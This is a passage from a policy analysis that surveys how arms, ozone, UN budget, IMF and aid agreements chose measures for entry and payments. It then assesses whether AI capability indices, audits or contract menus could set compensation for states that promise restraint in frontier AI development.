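Britain and the United States preferred to limit the weapons and forces that countries already had. In October 1926 the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) carried a cable from Paris saying the commission had endorsed the French view over their objections. The commission's experts then listed supplies that mattered in war, including food, steel, fuel, nitrates, sulphuric acid and rubber. They also acknowledged that a dye factory could quickly start making poison gas, so a count of weapons factories would miss part of a country's capacity.

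The draft convention that the commission completed in December 1930 proposed limits on soldiers, length of service, warships, aircraft and spending on weapons, but left the figures blank for a later conference to fill in. The commission's work produced no index or score for war potential. The conference opened in 1932, Germany withdrew in October 1933, and the talks collapsed the following year without a treaty.

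The commission may have failed to produce an index for political rather than technical reasons. Its members would have had to agree on how many trained soldiers a steelworks was worth. France stood to gain from a high number and Germany from a low one, and no one could test the answer in advance.

### Two lists of nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty classifies states by a past act rather than by their potential. Its text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met this definition: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a bomb.

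The test was easy to apply because the five states had announced their explosions and others had detected them. It does not measure how close a country without a bomb is to having one. Japan and Tuvalu have the same basic obligations and the same formal right to take part in peaceful nuclear cooperation, although only Japan has an advanced nuclear industry. The negotiators therefore obtained promises of restraint from most of the world without estimating any state's chance of building a bomb.

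The cut-off has caused lasting resentment. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so it cannot join as a nuclear-weapon state. It has long called the treaty discriminatory and has not joined. To change the definition, a majority of the parties would have to vote for it, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 uses a more elaborate test to decide which states must ratify it before it takes effect. According to *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an official commentary on the annexes, several governments insisted on ratification by the five nuclear-weapon states and three "threshold states", India, Israel and Pakistan. Others refused to accept a list that looked arbitrary or named only those eight. The negotiators therefore looked for neutral criteria that would include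 all eight.

A state is on the list if it meets three conditions:

- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the forum that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996.
- It formally took part in the conference's work that year.
- It appeared in the IAEA's April 1996 table of countries with power reactors or its December 1995 table of countries with research reactors.

The conference had decided on 17 June to admit Israel and other new members, one day before the date in the first condition. The second condition was meant to exclude Yugoslavia, whose seat was in dispute after it broke up. Many governments feared that listing Yugoslavia would amount to recognising one of its successors.

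Forty-four states met all three conditions. The reactor tables tied the list reasonably well to nuclear technology, but the membership condition produced some odd results. For example, the list includes Slovakia but not the Czech Republic, although both had nuclear power stations in 1996.

This list of 44 states is the closest precedent for an agreed input from a technical publication. The negotiators named the publication, table and edition, so later changes to the IAEA's data could not alter the list. They took yes-or-no facts from tables that the agency had compiled for another purpose. But the list gave each state on it a veto over the treaty's entry into force, and India objected to its inclusion. The treaty is still not in force, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists nine of the 44 that have not ratified it: China, Egypt, India, Iran,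 Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

### Consumption per person and payment for restraint

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, comes closest to paying states for restraint. Under Article 5, a developing country could delay the first controls by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much it damages ozone. Governments report the data themselves.

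A per-person limit allowed much higher totals for countries with more people. India had about 800 million people in 1987, so it could have used up to 240,000 tonnes a year within the limit. China could have used even more. Both governments declined to join at first because they wanted help with the cost of replacing the chemicals. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, with a budget of $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

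The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory. It doesn't estimate how much ozone damage a country would otherwise have caused or what its government would demand for stopping. An engineer can inspect a factory and compare the prices of two cooling systems, so it is easier to agree on a cost than on the value of a forgone opportunity. The parties still knew whose participation mattered most, as the extra $80 million shows.

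The protocol does not define "developing country", so the parties had to agree on a list. Countries could qualify under the consumption limit only until 1 January 1999. South Korea and Singapore are still in the group, although both are now rich.

The parties have also based baselines on future years. In September 2007 they agreed to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a later group of chemicals, and set developing countries' baseline at their average consumption in 2009 and 2010. A country that used more HCFCs in those two years would start from a higher limit.

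### Shares of the UN budget

The United Nations divides its costs among its 193 members according to their "capacity to pay", which it measures mainly by gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* requires the Committee on Contributions, a body of 18 experts, to use only "reliable, verifiable and comparable data". The Assembly votes on the resulting scale every three years.

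For 2025–2027, the calculation has these steps:

1. Convert each country's GNI to dollars, normally at market exchange rates, and average it over the last three years and the last six.
2. Subtract an allowance for the external debt of countries below a set income level.
3. Reduce the income that counts for countries with a low income per person.
4. Work out each country's share of the total, apply a minimum of 0.001% and maximums of 0.01% for the least developed countries and 22% for everyone else, and spread the difference among the other members.

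The United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page gives the reduction in the third step as 80%. This means 80% of the percentage by which a country's income per person falls below the threshold, which is the world average. If the threshold is $12,000 and a country's income per person is $3,000, the country is 75% below the threshold. The reduction is then 0.80 × 75% = 60%, so only 40% of the country's income counts.

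National income is an official statistic, but each adjustment to it is a political choice. The 22% maximum benefits only the United States, as China pays 20.004% for 2025–2027. The Assembly lowered the maximum from 25% in 2000, after the US Congress made paying American debts to the UN conditional on a smaller share. According to UN records, the committee has also discussed other thresholds for the low-income reduction, including one that allows for debt and one that rises with inflation. Each would shift costs between countries even if their incomes stayed the same.

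The members have renewed the scale despite these disputes. The Assembly approved the current one on 24 December 2024 by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly voting record. Russia had unexpectedly demanded a recorded vote in committee, where only Belarus, Comoros, Nicaragua and Sudan joined it in voting against, the United Nations reported. Parties to other agreements use the scale so that they don't have to negotiate a new one. Rich countries' contributions to the Montreal Protocol's fund, for example, are based on it.

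### IMF quotas

An IMF member's quota determines how much money it contributes, how much it can normally borrow and most of its voting power. The formula that guides quotas is a composite index in all but name:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is a country's percentage of the world total. GDP is weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are official holdings such as foreign currency and gold. The exponent of 0.95 slightly favours small members by reducing a 100-fold gap between two countries to about 79-fold. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

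Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, compare the formula's results with members' actual quotas:

| Member or group | Calculated share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.8% | 17.4% |
| China | 14.6% | 6.4% |
| Japan | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 22.1% | 26.5% |

The IMF's quota formula is only a guide, and China's actual share is less than half of what the formula gives it. Changing the shares requires 85% of the votes, so the United States, with 16.5%, can block any change. If voting power followed the formula, the American share would fall to 13.99% and the United States would lose that veto.

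Members have usually avoided the problem by raising quotas without redistributing them. On average, about 70% of past increases went to members in proportion to their existing quotas. The increase agreed in December 2023 was entirely proportional. In September 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS group of emerging economies were still asking the IMF to put that increase into effect, and they also wanted a "meaningful quota realignment" (The Pioneer, *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs*, 2026). The calculations continue, and the IMF (2025) has updated the underlying data through 2023.

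The variables are also in dispute. Colodenco and colleagues argue that openness double-counts flows across borders and favours rich economies. If applied in full, the formula would raise Luxembourg's quota share by 0.41 percentage points and Indonesia's by 0.37, although Indonesia has about 400 times as many people. Measuring GDP only at purchasing power parity would help most developing countries, because their output is larger on that measure than at market exchange rates.

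The first quota formula began with the answer. In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, who was designing the fund at the US Treasury, asked an economist on the staff for a formula based on national income, trade, and gold and dollar holdings. It had to give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain and China somewhat less again. The economist spent four days trying dozens of combinations and arrived at

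quota = (2% of income + 5% of gold and dollars + 10% of imports + 10% of the variation in exports) × (1 + exports ÷ income)

Many of the income figures were guesses. Even with favourable figures, the formula gave China a quota of only $350 million, while reasonable figures would have given France $700–800 million. President Roosevelt had promised China fourth place, so a Treasury list from January 1944 gave China $600 million and France $500 million. At the Bretton Woods conference that July, American officials told delegates that the quotas had a scientific basis but would not officially show them the formula. The head of the French delegation was furious to learn that France ranked below China.

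### Composite indices in development aid

The UN's list of least developed countries relies openly on composites. Countries on it can receive trade preferences, special funds and the 0.01% maximum in the UN budget. The Committee for Development Policy, a group of independent experts, reviews the list every three years with three criteria. These are the thresholds from its 2024 review:

| Criterion | To join the list | To leave it |
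|---|---|---|
| GNI per person | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human Assets Index (health and education) | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Economic and Environmental Vulnerability Index | 36 or more | 32 or less |

A country must meet all three criteria to join. To leave, it must normally pass two of the three thresholds at two consecutive reviews, although an income of $3,918 per person is enough alone. The gap between the two columns keeps a country near the line from moving on and off the list after small changes in its data. The Human Assets Index gives equal weight to six indicators, and the vulnerability index to eight. Most of the data come from governments and UN agencies, but the figures on disaster victims come from a database at a Belgian university.

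A UN expert committee recommends which countries should join or leave the list of least developed countries, but governments decide. In 2012 the committee recommended that Tuvalu leave because its income was high enough, although it was among the most vulnerable countries on the committee's own index. The UN's Economic and Social Council has repeatedly put off a decision on Tuvalu. Samoa and the Maldives received extra time to leave after tsunamis. Countries can also refuse to join, as Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe did after the committee found them eligible.

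Small island states have long argued that income is the wrong test of who needs cheap loans, since one hurricane can destroy much of a middle-income island's economy. Their campaign led to the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, which a UN panel completed in 2024. It has 26 indicators in two pillars, one for exposure to shocks and one for lack of resilience. The panel combined the pillars with a quadratic mean, which squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root. Scores of 80 and 20 give about 58, compared with 50 for an ordinary average, so a severe problem in one pillar counts for more.

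In August 2024 the General Assembly endorsed further work on the index and invited development banks and donors to consider using it voluntarily, but this gave no country a right to money. If lenders used the index to divide a fixed budget, giving more to vulnerable islands would leave less for other countries, including some much poorer ones.

The International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, uses country ratings to allocate money. World Bank staff rate each country's policies and institutions from 1 to 6 on 16 criteria, such as budget management and corruption. The Bank combines these ratings with a score for how well the country's existing projects are going. Under the formula adopted for loans and grants from 2017, a country's main allocation rises with its population and with the cube of the combined rating. A country rated 3.6 would receive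 (3.6 ÷ 3.0)³ = 1.73 times as much as an otherwise identical country rated 3.0. IDA also sets a minimum for each country and provides separately for states in conflict.

Borrowers have complained that the ratings depend on Bank staff's judgement, and the Bank did not publish them in full until 2006. But the formula has for many years influenced how billions of dollars are divided.

### What the cases have in common

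In this table, "entry" means deciding which states belong to a group, and "amounts" means deciding how much each state may have, must pay or can receive.

| Agreement or fund | Measure | Type | Source | Frozen or updated | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Tonnage of capital ships | Single | Governments | Frozen | Amounts |
| League disarmament plans | War potential | Composite | None agreed | Never calculated | None |
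| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear explosion before 1967 | Single | Public events | Frozen | Entry |
| Test-ban treaty | Conference membership and reactors | Yes-or-no tests | Conference and IAEA | Frozen | Entry |
| Montreal Protocol, Article 5 | Consumption per person | Single | Governments | Updated until 1999 | Entry |
| UN budget | National income, adjusted | Mainly single | Official statistics | Every three years | Amounts |
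| IMF quotas | Four economic variables | Composite | Official statistics | Data updated, quotas rarely | Guide to amounts |
| Least developed countries | Income and two indices | Composite | UN experts | Every three years | Mainly entry |
| Multidimensional Vulnerability Index | 26 indicators | Composite | UN panel | Updates planned | Voluntary guide |
| IDA allocations | Policy ratings, population and income | Composite | World Bank staff | Regularly | Amounts |

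The agreements on weapons and chemicals all used things that outsiders could count or observe, such as ships, explosions, reactors and kilograms. The only composite attempted for such an agreement was the League of Nations' measure of a country's wider potential, which was never finished. Composites are common in finance and aid, where they mostly decide a country's status or guide a later decision. These ten well-known cases include no composite that worked in an arms agreement, but they cannot prove that one would fail.

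Negotiators often had the result in mind before they chose the measure. The test-ban negotiators began with eight states, and White began with four quotas. A formula still helped them, because governments that would have rejected a list of names could accept a general rule. It stopped being useful when its results no longer matched the bargain, as happened at the IMF when China's economy grew.

None of the ten cases used a private organisation's ranking. The nearest parallel is the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency that has used ratings from Freedom House, a private American organisation, to help choose which countries can receive its grants. This is one donor's policy, and the countries being rated did not have to agree to the use of those ratings.

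IDA fits the pattern least well, because it uses a composite based partly on staff judgement to set how much aid each country gets, and governments have accepted the results. Its situation is unusual in two ways. The donors and the Bank control the formula, and a borrower that dislikes its rating can refuse the money but has nothing to withhold in return. The donors also want countries to raise their ratings, since better budgeting and less corruption make the aid more useful.

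## The case for and against using an index in a restraint bargain

Unlike IDA's borrowers, a state that might build frontier AI can withhold something the coalition wants, so the coalition would have to persuade it that an index sets fair compensation. The argument for using an index is stronger than the rankings' mixed record suggests, because a number can help two sides agree even if it isn't very accurate.

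### Why a crude number might be enough

The economist Thomas Schelling once asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that such focal points also settle negotiations. When many prices would suit both sides, they tend to settle on one that stands out, because each expects the other to do the same. A published index score with a named source is a focal point of this kind.

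The bargain can also work when the score is quite wrong. Suppose that success is worth $100 billion to a state (V) and would cost the coalition $300 billion (L), and that the state's true chance is 2%. Promising restraint then costs the state $2 billion on average and saves the coalition $6 billion, so any price in between leaves both better off. If the price is V times the chance implied by the index, it will fall in that range for any implied chance between 2% and 6%. The estimate can therefore be too high by a factor of up to L ÷ V, which is three here. A coalition that thinks frontier AI could kill everyone would put L far higher and could tolerate a much larger overestimate. Underestimates are more of a problem, because a state that knows its own chances will refuse an offer that is too low.

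A public source also limits special pleading. It keeps each delegation from quoting whichever statistic suits it, and a state that wants an exception to the method has to accept the same exception for others. That constraint had some effect even inside the World Bank. The Doing Business team dropped one rule that favoured China because it would also have helped other countries, although the team then raised China's score by other means.

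Finally, formulas often predict better than people do. Psychologists have compared the two since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical judgement. When William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in 2000, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only a small minority of the studies. Robyn Dawes found in 1979 that even formulas that gave equal weight to sensibly chosen variables could beat experts. Negotiators also have a motive to skew their estimates that those experts lacked, because their job is to get good terms. But the formulas predicted things like diagnoses and students' grades, which researchers could check in large numbers. Dawes's equal-weight formulas also only ranked cases, which is easier than giving each a probability.

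### The argument in five premises

To use an index as the agreed input in the pricing rule, its defenders need a more demanding argument:

1. The index measures what a state needs to develop frontier AI.
2. Its scores are stable under fair changes of method.
3. Negotiators can turn its scores into frontier odds.
4. States cannot cheaply manipulate their scores.
5. Both sides accept its publisher.
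6. Therefore, the parties can use the index to set the restraint price.

Many of the indicators in current indices have little relevance to building frontier AI. Those most closely related to training a model make up about 17% of the weight in Stanford's index, and the readiness indices mostly measure the use of AI, which is a poor guide to the ability to build it. Campus Technology reports Microsoft's estimate that 59.4% of working-age adults in the United Arab Emirates use AI tools, the highest share in the world, compared with 15.4% in China. Yet China came second in Microsoft's comparison of national models, while the UAE had no model in the top 200.

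A new index could do better by following the US Government Accountability Office's framework, *Artificial Intelligence*, which advises analysts to choose an outcome first and then pick indicators for it. The framework separates drivers, which help to cause the outcome, from signals, which show progress towards it. For frontier capacity, chips would be a driver and the performance of a country's best model would be a signal. The experts whom the agency surveyed overwhelmingly ranked research as the most important factor in AI development, followed by data, which partly supports indices that count papers. However, they were asked about competitiveness in developing AI, which a country can have without a frontier model.

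Even an index that measured the right inputs would miss joint projects. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. It argues that mid-sized states could still build frontier models by pooling computers, data and researchers. Suppose three states each have a 1% chance of reaching the frontier alone but a 20% chance together. With V at $100 billion, the pricing rule would offer them $3 billion in total to give up a joint chance worth $20 billion.

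The evidence on stability is more mixed. Levy Yeyati compared five indices and found an average correlation of 0.47. Adding two indices on AI governance and responsible AI lowered the average to 0.33. Across all seven, India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, while the United States' were only four apart. A defender could reply that these averages mix indices with different purposes, and that some pairs correlate strongly, such as Tortoise's and Stanford's (0.88) and Oxford Insights' and the IMF's (0.93). But even the sub-scores for innovation and research, which are meant to measure similar things, correlate at only 0.58 on average.

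The parties could ask for sensitivity tests before choosing one edition and freezing it. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) publishes such tests. Its ranks change most when geometric averages replace ordinary ones, largely because many countries score zero on some indicators. Tests like these could show each government what it would gain or lose from a method, which would make the choice better informed but not necessarily easier.

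The premise about odds is the weakest, since two plausible curves for converting index scores into odds gave prices of $1.5 billion and $16 billion for India's restraint. The best reply is that the parties need only a conversion they both accept, just as UN members pay dues under a formula whose 80% adjustment for low incomes is a political choice. But the UN formula adjusts national income, which is already a rough measure of what the formula is meant to capture. In a restraint bargain, the curve would determine most of the price, so agreeing on it would be almost as hard as agreeing on the price directly, and the index would save little argument.

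Setting a data cut-off date before the negotiations would remove most of the reward for manipulating a score, but it would mean using old data. It would not undo earlier efforts to raise scores. Levy Yeyati writes that countries already "invest for the index" and that the Emirates hired leading researchers to climb the innovation rankings. If those researchers stayed, a higher payment would be partly justified, because the country's chances would have risen along with its score.

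### Whose index would both sides accept?

Each government would have to defend the index's publisher at home, even if it had no complaint about the method. Stanford has the best claim to openness. Fattorini and colleagues compared their Stanford tool with the Tortoise, Oxford Insights and IMF indices and marked only their own as having publicly available data, so a state could check its score. But if the United States led the coalition, India would receive an American offer based on an American university's calculation.

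Tortoise and Oxford Insights are British, which would be a problem only if Britain were a party to the bargain. A bigger concern is that a private publisher can drop an index that no longer suits its business. Tortoise's latest edition dates from 2024. A directory entry for Oxford Insights' 2023 *Government AI Readiness Index*, by Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, classes the publisher as a for-profit business or social enterprise. Parties could also object that Oxford Insights does consultancy work for governments it ranks.

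ISTIC belongs to the Chinese government but has ranked the United States first every year. This is some evidence of independence, although no money depended on the result. In a restraint bargain, China would benefit from low scores for other countries if it were paying them, and from a high score for itself if it were receiving payments. ISTIC's record of ranking the United States first is little evidence that it would resist either incentive.

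Another Chinese index shows that an honest method can still cause offence. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, rank 40 countries on how well they govern AI. Their institutes are in Beijing, and a national science programme and the city's science commission funded the work. In the 2025 edition, China overtook the United States for first place. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety. That is a reasonable judgement for a governance index, but an American official would find it hard to accept a payment formula in which a Chinese state-funded team marked the United States down for a policy change after an election.

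The IMF is probably the easiest publisher for most governments to accept, because nearly all countries are members and already supply it with data, though China might object to the American veto over major IMF decisions. But the IMF's index is one of the least relevant, because it measures preparedness to adopt AI.

The parties could combine an American and a Chinese index in the hope that their biases offset each other. This might satisfy Washington and Beijing, but it would not protect South Korea or France if both publishers underrated them. A better option is to buy or copy the data and have a joint secretariat calculate the index under rules the parties have approved. The publisher's nationality would then matter less, but the parties would have to negotiate every choice the publisher had made.

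### Uses that ask less of an index

An index might be good enough to sort states into broad bands, each with its own standard payment. This requires no curve, and errors matter only near the boundaries. Zeng and colleagues already group countries into bands above 60 points, between 50 and 60, and below 50. ISTIC's scores have one obvious boundary, since 刘 reports a gap of 20.5 points between China and the third-placed country. Further down, scores are much closer together, so any boundary there would divide very similar states. Negotiators could reduce this problem by setting different thresholds for moving up and down, as the UN does for least developed countries.

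The index could instead set a minimum offer. A state that thought the minimum too low could ask for more, but it would have to provide evidence, for example by giving access to its data centres. This would move special pleading to a stage where the state has to prove its case. Underestimates would do less harm because a strong state could correct them, but overestimates would still cost the coalition money.

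A large change in a score could also trigger a review without automatically changing the payment. However, a state could build a frontier data centre and train a model on it before its score moved. Stanford's November 2025 edition used data up to 2024, whereas *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of such a data centre so far took about four months.

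*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) gives a reason to prefer fixed review dates. In its illustrative model, two rivals pause AI development when one is six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement. Both sides' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months, although neither side has advanced its models. A trigger based on model performance would miss this change. Under Gan's assumptions, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much, so the parties would want to review their terms before then.

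### Measuring something other than an index score

Finke proposes four tests for a condition in an AI treaty: accuracy, ease of verification, respect for sovereignty, and precedent. The tests are meant for deciding when to relax limits on AI, but they also suit a payment rule. Finke warns that more accurate conditions are usually harder to verify; each alternative to an index has some version of this problem.

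**Audited computing power and training runs.** Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips a state has, where they are and what they have trained. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. As Gan describes the plan, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters. The same records could support a payment. No international inspectorate exists yet. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

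Such an audit could miss a hidden site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names sophisticated, well-resourced governments as the main threat to such agreements, and they would have the means to hide one. Secret training on ordinary computers is a smaller concern. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concludes that a government could not hide its use of 5–10% of the world's computers for this purpose unless production of consumer hardware grew enormously. For pricing, the larger problem is that inspectors count what a state owns, while its chance of reaching the frontier also depends on what it could buy and how well it could use those resources. Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta seemed to struggle to reach the frontier despite abundant chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers.

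Measuring **the distance between a state's best model and the frontier** requires a test of the model and a rule about which models count as the state's own. Any testing company can check a public model. But a country's result can depend on a single model. CTech reports that Israel's place in Microsoft's list depended on AI21 Labs' Jamba Large 1.7. A model can also be only partly a country's own. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes fully indigenous models from Indian-led models with foreign components and from foreign models adapted in India. A country could quickly close most of its measured gap by adapting a foreign model, unless the agreement excluded adapted models.

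An index's scale can also change. Globaia, which charts AI progress, says Epoch AI refits its whole capabilities index as it adds models and tests, so old scores can shift by a few points. Globaia previously used another company's index, but a new version re-scored only the newest models, so it could no longer show the race since 2023. Even a stable index of how far behind a state is would not show how fast it could catch up. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up, but would take only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

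**A joint expert panel or forecasting tournament** could estimate a state's chance of reaching the frontier directly, using confidential evidence that no index includes. Each side could nominate some of the experts, and the parties could use the median estimate. Finke expects governments to resist being bound by an expert council on AI risk, because they may weigh the risks differently and see its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty. A panel that sets payments would face similar resistance.

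A forecasting tournament would add a record of accuracy. Organisers commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the odds are very low, it takes many questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones, because their scores are so close. If a state fails, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and one of 1% scores 0.0001. And if a deal succeeds, so that the state accepts payment and never tries, nobody learns whether it would have reached the frontier. The organisers would have to score forecasters on related questions, such as whether a country will have 100,000 advanced chips by a certain date, and hope that skill carries over.

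The coalition could pay a modest sum at first and more if a comparable state outside the agreement reached the frontier. The parties would need to know only whether that had happened, and they could name an arbitrator to decide. This fails if every comparable state signs, because none would then be outside the agreement. The coalition might also refuse to pay years later, or avoid owing the second payment by keeping chips from the outsider. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to work hard to satisfy a treaty condition whatever its purpose, and governments with billions at stake would probably do the same.

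The coalition could also offer a menu of contracts and let each state choose. It would need to know the plausible range of odds and how states with different odds would respond to each contract, but not any particular state's odds. The standard theory assumes that the other party knows its own situation before it decides whether to join. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) makes this assumption and sets the value of staying out at zero. In a restraint bargain, staying out is worth p × V, so a stronger state needs a better offer, and the menu has to make that offer unattractive to weaker states.

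### One state under a band, a formula and a menu

An imaginary state, M, scores 17 in Stanford's 2025 edition, close to South Korea and the United Kingdom. It is a middle power of the kind that, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI. V is $100 billion and L is $300 billion. M knows whether its chance of reaching the frontier is 2% or 10%, but the coalition considers the two equally likely. M will therefore accept no less than $2 billion if it is weak (2%) and $10 billion if it is strong (10%). Its restraint is worth $6 billion or $30 billion to the coalition, respectively.

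Under the band, every state with between 10 and 30 points receives $4 billion. Under the formula, the gentler illustrative curve turns M's 17 points into odds of 6.9% and a price of $6.9 billion. The menu has two options:

- M can take $2 billion without an audit.
- M can put down a $1 billion deposit and undergo an audit of its chips, researchers and past models. If it passes, it receives $10.25 billion and gets its deposit back. If it fails, it loses the deposit but can still take the $2 billion.

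Suppose a strong M would pass the audit 80% of the time and a weak M 10% of the time. A weak M would expect 0.1 × $10.25 billion + 0.9 × $1 billion ≈ $1.9 billion from the audit, so it would take the safe $2 billion. A strong M that failed would leave and keep its chance, worth $10 billion, but lose the deposit, which would leave it with $9 billion. Before the audit, a strong M would expect 0.8 × $10.25 billion + 0.2 × $9 billion = $10 billion, just enough for it to take part.

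| Offer | If M's odds are 2% | If M's odds are 10% | Coalition's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band, $4 billion | Accepts | Refuses | $1 billion |
| Formula, $6.9 billion | Accepts | Refuses | −$0.45 billion |
| Same payment for all, $10 billion | Accepts | Accepts | $8 billion |
| Menu | Takes $2 billion | Takes the audit and joins 80% of the time | $10 billion |

The formula does worst here even though its estimate of 6.9% is close to the true average of 6%. A payment based on average odds is too low for a strong M and higher than a weak M requires. Only a weak M accepts it, and that is the M the coalition least needs to restrain. Better calibration would not fix this, because M would still have information about its own odds that the index lacks. If a change of method raised M's score by three points, the formula payment would rise to $11.9 billion, which M would accept whether it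 was weak or strong, while the band payment would stay at $4 billion.

The menu has its own weaknesses. Its pass rates are invented, and nobody has run such an audit. If a strong M failed, the coalition would want to reopen talks, but a weak M that expected a second chance would have less reason to avoid the audit. M could also buy chips to improve its chance of passing, so the auditors would have to assess its capacity as of a past date.

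In all these prices, V is the value left after subtracting the cost of trying. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. If M had to pay $20.6 billion to compete for a gross prize of $100 billion, even a 10% chance of winning would not justify the expense unless the cluster had other uses. M would then give up little by promising restraint, and the coalition could offer far less.

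An index could still have a role in the menu. If the coalition used the band's $4 billion as the safe option, both kinds of M would make the same choices as before, and the coalition's average gain would fall only from $10 billion to $9 billion. In return, the coalition would no longer need to know that a weak M's odds were exactly 2%, since $4 billion would be enough for any state with odds of up to 4%.
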